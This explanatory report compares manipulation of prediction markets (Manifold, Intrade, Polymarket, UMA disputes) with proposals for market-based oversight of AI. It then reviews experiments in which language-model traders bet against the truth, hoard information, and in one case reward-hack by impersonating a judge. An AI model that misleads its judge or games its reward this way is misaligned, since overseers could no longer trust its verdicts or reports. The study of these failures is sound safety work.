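Deck's manipulator most closely resembles an AI model that has read a program nobody else has read. The manipulator knew the answer, the other traders had only hints, and the people relying on the market had only what they saw there. The experiment was easier than the oversight problem because the eight traders' signals, if pooled, would usually have given the right answer, whereas an engineer who has read none of the code has no such signals. The shares also paid according to the truth, which the manipulator couldn't change.

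In another respect the experiment was harsher, because Deck's manipulators cared only about causing mistakes and lost nothing by trading badly. An AI model, by contrast, is trained to pursue a reward, and any preference for a wrong answer has to compete with that reward.

The lone trader in Teschner's experiment is the closest match for a model with no such preference. That trader knew everything, wanted only market profit, and faced a decision maker who knew nothing. Adding one equally informed rival stopped the manipulation, whereas eight partly informed traders failed to stop it in Deck's market. But Teschner's traders had no outside stake, so the experiment can't show whether an equally informed rival would have stopped Deck's manipulators, who didn't mind losing money.

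## How long forced price moves last on real betting markets

On a real betting market, unlike in a laboratory, anyone who notices a false price can try to profit from correcting it. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested how well this works by placing random bets in hundreds of markets and tracking how long the price changes lasted.

### Random bets in 817 markets

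The markets were on Manifold, a platform where people bet a play currency called mana on anything from wars to the Oscars. At the time, users could donate their winnings to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. Manifold's prices are fairly accurate despite the low stakes. Events priced near 40% have happened about 40% of the time.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in the "yes" group, lowered it by 5 points in the "no" group, and left the control group alone. No bet cost more than 200 mana, or $2. They then compared average prices across the groups.

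| Time after the bet | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

By the first hourly reading, other traders had undone only a little of the push. After a week, the "yes" group's average was still 4.4 points above the control group's, and the "no" group's was still 3.1 points below it. The gap at 60 days is less certain and could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 points, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

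Some kinds of market recovered faster than others.

| Feature of the market | Gap after a week, with the feature | Gap after a week, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous day | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| At least the median number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant at the 5% level. It also suggests that the pushes lasted so long because few people were paying attention. Rasooly and Rozzi report that only 104 of the roughly 550 markets they pushed had seen any trading in the previous day.

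Correcting the price also paid very little. If $2 had pushed a market from 0.50 to 0.55, a trader sure that 0.50 was right would have had to risk $1.81 to push it back, for an expected profit of about 10 cents. Hanson expects a manipulator's losses to attract informed traders, but so small a profit, which would go to charity, won't attract many.

### Why prices came only part of the way back

Even if everyone is watching, the traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's model also stop correcting the price before it is quite right, because they dislike risk and have limited money.

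Suppose eleven traders have 100 units of money each and all believe the probability is 0.50. An outsider spends about 106 units to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.55. To return it to 0.50, the traders would have to put about 95 units into "no" shares. At 0.55, each would be willing to bet about 9 units, which together would be enough. But the bet becomes less attractive as the price falls, and at 0.50 none of them wants to hold any shares. The price therefore settles at about 0.524, where each trader is willing to stake about 4.5 units, and about half of the increase remains even though all eleven know the right price.

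In the model's standard case, the eleven traders' beliefs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the traders undo only 40% of the push. A group of 61 traders, which has more money in total, undoes 82%.

Traders who learn from the price correct it less. If each of the eleven traders moves their belief 60% of the way towards the current price, together they undo 26% of the push, and if they adopt the price as their belief, they undo none of it. This may be why prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders another estimate to go by.

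### Markets that paid cash

Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points between December 2024 and February 2025, spending $15.72 per market on average.

The gap between the two groups fell from 8.0 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. Manifold then closed the cash markets, so only 89 of them have prices for a seventh day. The gap in those 89 was 3.5 points. Prices recovered faster than in the first experiment, but the cash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, traders had undone 43% of the push in the cash markets and 51% in the mana markets. Real money therefore made no obvious difference, although a difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

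### Why earlier studies found a quicker recovery

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with a similar one that had received no such bet. The bets visibly changed the odds while they were in place, and they seemed to draw a little extra money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero. Camerer suggests that some bettors took the bets for inside information and others didn't, so their reactions roughly cancelled out.

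The racetrack results are compatible with the Manifold results. Racetrack odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect and leaves only its influence on other people's bets. Rasooly and Rozzi left their Manifold bets in place, so the price could recover only if other people spent money to move it.

The findings in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) are harder to reconcile with Manifold's. In 2000, one of the two economists made 11 rounds of trades in the presidential election markets of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, they raised the chosen contract's price by about 4% within half an hour. Half of the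 increase was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve.

The Iowa markets had about a thousand active traders, who could check prices against a steady supply of polls and news. The Manifold markets in the experiment averaged 27 traders and often concerned questions that nobody else was forecasting. Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that both differences affect how long a forced price move lasts. Eleven rounds of trading are also too few to rule out a small effect that lasted longer.

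Rhode and Strumpf also studied an attack by someone else. On 15 October 2004, a single investor's sales on the exchange TradeSports cut the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. A few minutes later, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported the fall, and the sales involved only about $20,000, a tenth of the price of a full-page advertisement in that newspaper. If the investor wanted publicity, a few minutes were enough. A brief price move can also be enough when a contract settles before anyone can react, as with the five-minute Bitcoin contracts described in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026).

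Recovery was slower in New York's election betting markets, where political parties bet openly between 1880 and 1944. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 occasions when newspapers reported accusations that someone was betting to distort the odds. When the accused were backing a Democrat for president, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points over two days and then fell sharply. When state and city elections are included, prices were still above their earlier range five days after such an accusation. The newspapers may sometimes have mistaken a response to real news for manipulation.

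Studies of past attacks share this weakness, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack. *Manipulation in political stock markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) reports evidence of manipulation in two markets on Berlin's 1999 state election. Rasooly and Rozzi accept that such studies prove people try to manipulate markets, but doubt that the studies can show how well the attempts work.

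### A trader who kept paying

All these cases involve pushes that ended. A manipulator with enough money can instead hold the price in place.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade in the 2012 US presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange. One trader bet only on Mitt Romney to beat Barack Obama, placed about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks, and lost almost $7 million.

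On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents per dollar of payout. Nobody could push the price below that range without first selling to all those buyers. Similar offers to sell Obama contracts kept Obama's price from rising much above 70 cents. As results came in that evening, Obama's price climbed on Betfair, a larger British exchange, but barely moved on Intrade. The Romney trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold Intrade's price down. When the trader paused at about 9 p.m., Intrade's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

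Other people could have profited from the price difference between the exchanges long before that. Rothschild reports that at one moment on 3 October, Romney contracts were on sale for 19.6 cents on Betfair while buyers on Intrade were offering 29.8. Someone who bought on Betfair and sold on Intrade would have tied up 89.8 cents and received a dollar after the election, whoever won. That is a return of about 11% in five weeks, before fees. But the trade required cash on both exchanges and exposed the trader to changes in the value of the pound. On election night, nobody could transfer new money to Intrade in time to use it.

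Rothschild and Sethi can't be sure what the trader wanted, but they think it more plausible that the trader hoped to keep up donations, morale and turnout for Romney than that the bets were meant to make a profit or insure against other losses. Someone who expected Romney to win should have bet on Betfair, where bets on Romney were cheaper, though Betfair was harder for Americans to use. The bets would also have been poor insurance for someone who stood to lose money if share prices rose, because the stock market wasn't responding to the candidates' chances as it had in 2004.

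They doubt that this worked, because anyone could see that Betfair's price was different, and people pointed out the gap on social media. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, calls the attempt "modestly successful" and notes that the market's forecasts were still highly accurate overall.

### A large bettor with private polling

In October 2024, a trader on Polymarket looked much like the one on Intrade. Four accounts were steadily buying contracts on Donald Trump to win the presidential election, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *The Trump-Betting Whale Speaks Out* that the purchases had raised Trump's odds. A Frenchman who called himself Théo controlled all four accounts. He had bet about $30 million, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets* that he was doing it only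 for the money.

Théo thought the polls were missing people who didn't want to admit that they supported Trump. He paid for private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and Entrepreneur reports that he found the results "mind-blowing". According to a journalist's account reposted by Grey Swan Fraternity, he saw the results at the end of October and then raised his stake to $80 million. Trump won, and Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that Théo made almost $79 million, according to The Block.

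If this account is right, Théo had private information when he made his later bets, and they moved the price towards what that information supported. But he had bet $30 million based on his own reading of public polls before he commissioned the private one. Anyone who treated the October price rise as a sign of private polling would have been mistaken, even though the bets won.

The election result doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the right probability was 0.5 without Théo's evidence, and that his evidence, if good, raised it to 0.7. Trump's victory was then only 1.4 times as likely if the evidence was good as if it was worthless. Someone who had given the evidence a 50% chance of being good before the election should now raise that to 58%.

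Other traders also couldn't tell much from how he traded. A manipulator might use several accounts and buy in only one direction, but so might an informed trader who didn't want the price to rise before he had finished buying. He couldn't easily sell his position, either. Sherwood News reports that the four accounts held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College, so selling them would have crashed the price.

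### When a price change should last

Traders should completely reverse a price change they know is random, but they should leave some of it in place if it might reflect real evidence. Suppose a trade moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60. The right price is 0.60 if the trade reflects good evidence and 0.50 if it reflects none. Other traders can't tell which is true, so they should settle on a price in between, based on how likely they think each explanation is.

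| Chance that the trade reflects good evidence | Price the others should settle on | Error if the trade meant nothing | Error if the evidence was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1 point | 9 points |
| 50% | 0.55 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 0.59 | 9 points | 1 point |

As in the theory of outside stakes, a false trade does the most damage when the others have good reason to trust the trader.

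An anonymous $2 bet deserves very little trust. If Manifold's traders had thought there was a 10% chance that such a bet reflected good evidence, they should have undone 90% of the price change it caused. They undid 25% in a week, so inattention and low stakes explain most of the remaining change better than reasonable caution does.

The Iowa experiment gives a little evidence that traders trust some price changes more than others. The Iowa exchange had two markets on the same election, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's share of the vote. Someone with inside information would have reason to trade in both. The effect of Rhode and Strumpf's random trades on prices lasted about a day when they traded in both markets, but was almost gone in five hours when they traded only in the market on the winner. Only four rounds involved both markets, though, so the difference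 could be chance.

How long a forced price lasts probably also depends on the size of the push and the size of the market. The 44-point fall on TradeSports was hard to believe and vanished in minutes, while Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their 5-point pushes lasted partly because the new prices looked plausible. They also expect a push of a given size to last longer in a very large market, where it would cost more to undo and would look more like the work of an informed trader. Nobody has yet tested this with random bets on a platform the size of Polymarket.

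An AI model that has read a whole program resembles the trader in the last row of the table if the other traders believe it is honest. Traders on Intrade could compare its price with Betfair's, and some traders on Manifold could look at Metaculus, but there may be no independent estimate for a program that only one model has read.

If several AI models trade in the same market, the operator could repeat Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment to measure how much the models defer to one another. The operator would make random trades under different models' names and record how much of each resulting price change the other models reversed. If they left the price changed whenever the trades appeared to come from the best-informed model, that model could mislead them in the same way.

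## Real markets in which traders moved the outcome or the ruling

The traders on Intrade and Manifold could change a price but not the event it was meant to forecast. With some newer contracts, a trader can also change the event or influence the people who rule on it, much as a model's arguments can change a judge's verdict.

### Buying Bitcoin to win a bet on Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes. Until August, each contract settled on single price readings at the start and end of the period, taken from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader holding "up" shares could therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, raise the price to at least its starting level, and collect $1 per share.

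Dai and colleagues looked for such purchases on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They measured the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period. Relative to the rest of the period, this imbalance was about 50% larger after the contract launched than before. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, so that a small price change could decide it. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

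They then classed as suspect the tenth of periods (1,613 of 16,073) in which the final imbalance was largest compared with the rest of the period. The table shows how often the less likely side won. The "pushed" columns cover suspect periods in which the late Bitcoin trading favoured that side.

| Price of the more likely side | Single reading, normal | Single reading, pushed | 60-second average, normal | 60-second average, pushed |
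|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

Under the original rule, when a late burst of trading went against a side whose market price implied at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost about 34% of the time. Suppose a trader has bought 10,000 shares in the other side at 10 cents each, for $1,000 in total. If the 34% rate applies, the shares pay $3,400 on average. Even if buying and reselling the Bitcoin costs $500, the trader makes an average profit of $1,900.

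The 34% probably overstates what manipulators achieved. Any late burst of buying makes "up" more likely to win, whatever the buyer's motive, and the normal periods used for comparison include periods with no such burst.

The profits are also hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues count an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five suspect periods and made at least $2,000 in them. By that rule, 821 of about 243,000 accounts took $8.2 million in under two months, mostly from ordinary traders, and roughly broke even outside the suspect periods. But traders who were just lucky in those periods would show the same pattern, so the spike in Binance trading is better evidence of manipulation.

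Dai and colleagues reject the innocent explanation that the spike came from professional traders who had sold "up" shares and were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves against a rise. Those traders' exposure built up throughout each period, but the Bitcoin purchases came almost entirely at the end. And when one side is nearly certain to win, small moves in Bitcoin barely change the value of the shares, so there is little to protect against.

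### Settling on an average

Bloomberg reported the study in July 2026, and on 7 August Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used the average over 60 seconds, so a push on the price in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as much.

That arithmetic partly explains the pushed side's lower win rate after the switch (last column of the table), but it does not explain the change in traders' behaviour. In the 79 days before the switch, the final jump in Binance trading was still about 3.3 times as large in near-even contracts as in the others. In the 79 days from 14 August, Dai and colleagues could detect no such difference. They also found little sign that traders had started spreading their pushes over the whole minute. The new rule still allowed anyone to buy Bitcoin at the last moment, so traders apparently stopped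 because it was no longer profitable.

A longer contract seems to help too. When Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled on single readings, the final imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from the line in fifteen minutes, so one push is less likely to decide the result.

An operator could copy the averaging rule by recording the judge's opinion at several points in a run and using the average as the verdict. This would reduce the effect of a misleading last argument, but the average would also include opinions the judge formed before hearing important evidence. Averaging also works best against effects that fade, as when Bitcoin's price falls back after a trader stops pushing it up. A judge who accepts a false argument in round 3 may still believe it in round 10.

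The Bitcoin market has another defence that Hubinger's scheme lacks. In Dai and colleagues' model, the more often the manipulator pushes the price, the less the market makers on the Bitcoin exchange adjust their prices in response to a late purchase, so she doesn't push every time. The smaller adjustment weakens each push because the market makers set the price that settles the contract. Hubinger's predictor can learn to expect a misleading argument, but that doesn't make the judge harder to mislead.

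### A weather sensor and a list of words

The suspected manipulation in Paris was cruder and involved tampering with a weather sensor. Polymarket's daily contracts on the city's temperature settled on readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Twice in April 2026, the reading jumped unexpectedly and some traders won by betting on the higher temperature, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim). *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for that month's Paris contracts. Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the sensor and its data and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering.

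If somebody did tamper with the sensor, they changed the recorded temperature but not the actual one, so other thermometers in Paris could expose the tampering. An engineer who relies on an AI model's summary of a program has only one source of evidence, which the model controls.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, publicly changed the outcome of bets on which words people would say during the company's call with investors on 30 October 2025. Traders had placed the bets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $84,000 at stake according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). At the end of the call, according to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Armstrong said he had been distracted by following the market, then added "the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3" so that they would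 count.

"Yes" was the correct ruling because the contracts depended only on whether someone said the words. But Armstrong said them because people were betting on them, so the result gave no information about what Coinbase cared about that quarter.

Armstrong is not known to have placed a bet, and he may have said the five words only to amuse people. A trader with "yes" shares in all five would have had a financial reason to ask him a question that would lead him to say them. That trader would be much like one who profits by steering a judge, except that a judge during training, unlike Armstrong, would probably not know which answer the trader wanted.

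### How token holders settle a dispute

Many Polymarket contracts depend on events that no automatic feed can report. For these, Polymarket has relied on UMA, a separate project that lets the owners of its digital token vote on disputed answers. The usual process has these steps:

1. After the event, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has about two hours to challenge the answer by putting down an equal deposit. If nobody does, the answer stands and the contract pays out.
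3. After a first challenge, the process starts again with a new proposal.
4. If someone challenges the second proposal as well, the question goes to the token holders.
5. They vote secretly and then reveal their votes, each stage lasting about a day. A vote counts in proportion to the number of tokens the voter has committed.
6. The winning answer settles the contract. Voters who chose it earn tokens, while those who didn't lose a small part of their holding.

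EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a dispute that had reached its final stage in early December 2026. The contract was on whether anyone would use the accounts thought to belong to Bitcoin's unknown inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, by the end of the year. Traders had challenged two proposals to settle the contract as "yes". Under the contract's rules, Arkham, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, decides which accounts are Satoshi's, so the ruling depends on Arkham's labels as well as on the token holders' votes.

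UMA's secret vote makes it harder for voters to copy one another, but the payments still reward them for agreeing with the majority. Someone who believes the right answer is no, but expects most votes to go to yes, does better by voting yes. Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market also pays people for matching other people's reports, but it gives later traders a reason to use their own evidence. UMA's voters may instead be looking at the same news stories and guessing how everyone else will read them.

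Voters can also hold shares in the contract they are ruling on. Suppose a voter has committed tokens worth $1 million and would lose 0.1% of them, or $1,000, for voting with the minority. The voter owns shares that pay $50,000 if the ruling is yes. If a yes vote raises the chance of that ruling by 5 percentage points, it is worth $2,500 to the voter, more than the $1,000 penalty even if the voter were certain to incur it.

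### A minerals deal and a suit

In March 2025, the token holders ruled on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. People had traded about $7 million on the question. Ukrainian officials had said in February that they had agreed terms, but the planned signing fell through, and the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. The token holders still ruled yes, and the contract's price rose from about 9% to 100%.

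Traders accused one large holder of using three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. A quarter of the votes could not have won alone, but voters who expect a large block to go one way have a reason to join it. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

The second dispute was over a much larger market, in which people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. On 24 June, he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Traders challenged proposals to settle the contract as yes, and in July the token holders ruled no.

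People who lost money again accused large token holders of voting for their own bets. The ruling can't show whether they did, because reasonable people disagreed about the clothes. In August 2025, UMA began allowing only 37 approved accounts to propose answers on Polymarket contracts. This should reduce careless or dishonest proposals, but anyone could still challenge a proposal, and the token holders kept the final vote.

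Once a dispute like this begins, the price forecasts how the vote will go, just as Hubinger's predictor forecasts the judge's verdict, right or wrong.

The two disputes illustrate different problems for an operator. If the question is whether a program sends passwords to an outside address, further checking can show that a ruling was wrong, as with the minerals deal. A dispute over whether a program is "safe" is more like the one over the suit, because a trader that can persuade the judge to adopt a convenient definition may not need to mislead them about any fact.

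### When insiders bet

Insider trading is a separate problem, because a trader can use secret information without changing the outcome or the ruling. Shortly before the US and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought "yes" shares on the strike, some for as little as ten cents. They made about $1.2 million, according to *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026). If the buyers knew about the attack, their purchases made the price more accurate.

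Nechepurenko also reports a broader estimate by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, who screened more than 210,000 combinations of accounts and markets for suspicious trading. They looked for unusually large bets, good timing, bets in one direction and high profits. The trades they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million over two years. Because high profits were one of the criteria, some of that success comes from the selection, and the total may include profits from traders who were skilled or lucky.

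Nechepurenko tries to measure leaks from prices instead, by asking how much of a price's total move came before the first public news. If a contract opens at 0.20, reaches 0.60 just before the news and settles at yes, half of the move came early:

(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

In a trial on 725 markets, Nechepurenko estimated when the news broke from when each contract settled. The resulting scores did not distinguish these markets from a comparison group. More accurate news times might help, but Nechepurenko concludes that finding insiders also requires information about who is trading. A price can rise early because someone has inside information or because the public evidence is good.

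The documented cases mostly involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date. An insider who knows the date can buy "yes" cheaply, which improves the forecast. An official who also controls the date can buy "no", delay the event until the contract expires, and profit from changing the decision.

US law treats manipulation and the use of inside information separately. Regulated exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and Dai and colleagues note that the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reaffirmed this for event contracts in 2026. The commission's rules also ban trading on information that someone obtained by fraud or used in breach of a duty, but they allow some other trading on private knowledge. A farmer, for example, may use what he knows about his own crop. A 2010 law also bars federal employees from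 trading derivatives on secret government information.

These rules are hard to apply to anonymous accounts on a platform that people can reach from anywhere. Some governments have instead tried to keep their residents off it. In July 2026, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

By contrast, an operator who trains an AI trader wants it to trade on inside information. A model that has read the whole program has this information, and the scheme exists to extract it, so a rule against informed trading would defeat the purpose. The danger comes from letting the same model influence the verdict that determines its reward.

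### How a judge in training differs

UMA's voters may own shares in the answer they choose, and they lose tokens if they vote against the majority. A human judge in Hubinger's scheme has no such stake and no majority to follow. That removes the conflict of interest behind the accusations in both Ukrainian disputes, but the judge can still be wrong. Replacing the human with a language model might bring back part of the conflict if the judge and the trader had learned the same preferences in training.

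Traders also have to risk more to move the outcome in most real markets than in training. The Bitcoin manipulator has to risk money on an exchange and gets nothing unless the price crosses the threshold. Hubinger's trader stakes nothing and can profit from a misleading argument even if the judge's final estimate is on the correct side of 0.5.

An operator has one advantage over Polymarket, which is that it can run experiments. Dai and colleagues had to infer manipulation from trading patterns around the contract's launch because they couldn't see traders' intentions or rerun the same five minutes without the suspected manipulation. An operator can repeat a run with a different judge, or with the last argument removed, and see how the verdict changes. It can also plant leaks in some programs to measure how often the judge is wrong.

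But planted leaks test the judge only on faults the operator already knows how to create. The minerals ruling caused an outcry because anyone could check whether Ukraine had signed a deal. If a judge wrongly clears a program that nobody else has read, there may be no one to object.

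## What trials with language models and human judges have shown

Nobody appears to have trained Hubinger's trader, the model that writes arguments to move a forecast of the judge's verdict, on the reward he proposed. But researchers have tested parts of the scheme, and some have trained a model on the related task of persuading a weaker judge.

### Two copies of one model

Gho and colleagues ran the fullest trial so far, using copies of one language model as the predictor and the trader. The two took turns much as Hubinger describes, for at most ten predictions. Each time, the predictor gave an answer and its reasons.

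The experiment was repeated with 16 models from three families, on five sets of two-choice questions. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge, and Scruples contains dilemmas from online advice forums. The two ETHICS sets cover basic moral intuitions and fairness. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the predictor's first answer to its last.

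| Model family | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA | Scruples | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and OpenAI's two open models each did worse on four of the five sets. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by about 1 point on average. Mid-sized Qwen models gained the most, up to 20 points. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't make good use of the arguments, and that the largest were too confident or had little room to improve.

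A trader trying to move the prediction usually argues against the predictor's current belief, which helps if the predictor is wrong but can do harm if it is right. A gain of 6 points could mean that the arguments corrected 6 answers in 100 and made none wrong, or that they corrected 20 and made 14 wrong. Gho and colleagues report only the net change, so their results don't show how often a false argument succeeded.

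The trial also left out most of what could make the scheme fail. Neither copy received a reward or learned anything from one run to the next. There was no judge, so the predictor stated its own opinion instead of forecasting a judge's. The trader knew nothing that the predictor didn't. Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith on both sides and did not explore resistance to deceptive traders.

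Another doubt is that the baseline was the predictor's first answer, and a model might improve just by thinking again. A later experiment gives some evidence against this. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had a small Llama model revise its own answers to TruthfulQA for three rounds, and its accuracy fell by 9 points. But this result comes from one model, which was not from the family that gained most in the trial.

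The notebook that Holmes built in 2024, a forerunner of this trial, did not measure whether its models' answers improved.

### Traders told to bet against the truth

Begin and colleagues tested dishonest traders in an ordinary betting market that paid according to the right answer. Ten copies of the Llama model started with $100 each and traded through an LMSR on 50 TruthfulQA questions. The experimenters told some copies to work out the right answer and bet against it. They also ran debates in which similar mixtures of honest and dishonest copies exchanged arguments.

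| Honest copies | Dishonest copies | Accuracy of the market | Accuracy of the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 68% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 59% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 60% | 44% |

The market never beat a single copy answering alone, which was right 70% of the time. But the market held up better than debate when most of the copies were lying. Begin and colleagues think misleading arguments spread through the debates faster than anyone could correct them. In the market, the copies also kept their winnings and losses from one question to the next, so a copy that bet against the truth would usually have had less to bet later. Hubinger's trader is more like the debaters, because it stakes nothing.

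The dishonest copies did much less harm under a rule that cancelled their bets whenever the right answer's price was already above 0.65. With eight dishonest copies and two honest ones, the rule raised accuracy from 55% to 77%. The experimenters wrote the rule into a program and the models never chose to hold back, although Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves. A trader with a stake outside the market might keep betting at a loss, as the Romney trader on Intrade apparently did.

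The experiment also measured how far copies of one model make the same mistakes, which matters for any scheme that relies on later copies to correct earlier ones. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, then N copies are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters, and forty copies were worth hardly any more. Across different model families the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten models worth about 2.2. Part of the cause is the training that teaches models to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

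### Traders with private information

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tested markets in which three AI agents each received a private yes-or-no signal and took turns trading through an LMSR, which again paid according to the right answer. In one version, the answer was yes only if all three signals were yes, which is a three-person form of the two-bit market. In theory, rational traders would bring the price to the right answer in every equilibrium.

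The agents managed this when one of the signals was no, because whoever held it knew the answer. When all three were yes, the median market gave the right answer a probability of only 0.73. In the hardest version, each agent saw the other two agents' signals but not its own, and the answer was yes if exactly two of the three were yes. The median probability there was 0.5, no better than chance.

Telling agents to maximise their total profit, rather than their profit in the current round, made no detectable difference to the market's accuracy or to how much the agents revealed. In 99% of markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes, which the study counts as hoarding information. This is weak evidence, since people also write less in public than in their own notes. Another AI model rated how much each comment revealed about the agent's signal, which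 is a more direct measure. By that measure, agents became more deceptive after reading about the results of earlier markets.

The agents didn't seem to be withholding information as part of a plan. They were more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where nothing ended at round 3 or 6. They did not become more truthful at their own last trade, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

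Most of these agents ran on small or older models. In April 2026, the experimenter added three of the strongest models at the time. They reached the right price more often than the earlier models in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they did not, but their prices were near 0.5, whereas the earlier models had made confident mistakes. Models have improved a lot since then, so a trader trained today might plan even though the traders in the earlier markets did not.

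Training could also teach strategies that a prompt does not bring out. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language models to trade in a repeated version of Kyle's market using reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats whatever earned a reward. The models learned strategies that earned rewards against their training rivals, but only ones they readily tried. The resulting prices could look the same whether a trader was following a habit or punishing rivals who stopped cooperating. To tell these apart, the experimenters copied a run, forced one trader to act differently in the copy, and compared the other traders' responses with those in the original. An operator could test a trained trader in Hubinger's scheme similarly, by changing a prediction partway through a run.

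### What a model learns when it is paid to persuade

The closest experiment to training Hubinger's trader comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge model accepted its solution. The experimenters knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

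The solver's accuracy in mathematics rose to about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A predictor trained on that judge's verdicts would have learned to forecast that the judge would accept these solutions. Unlike this solver, Hubinger's trader would at least have another round in which it could earn a reward by exposing the trick.

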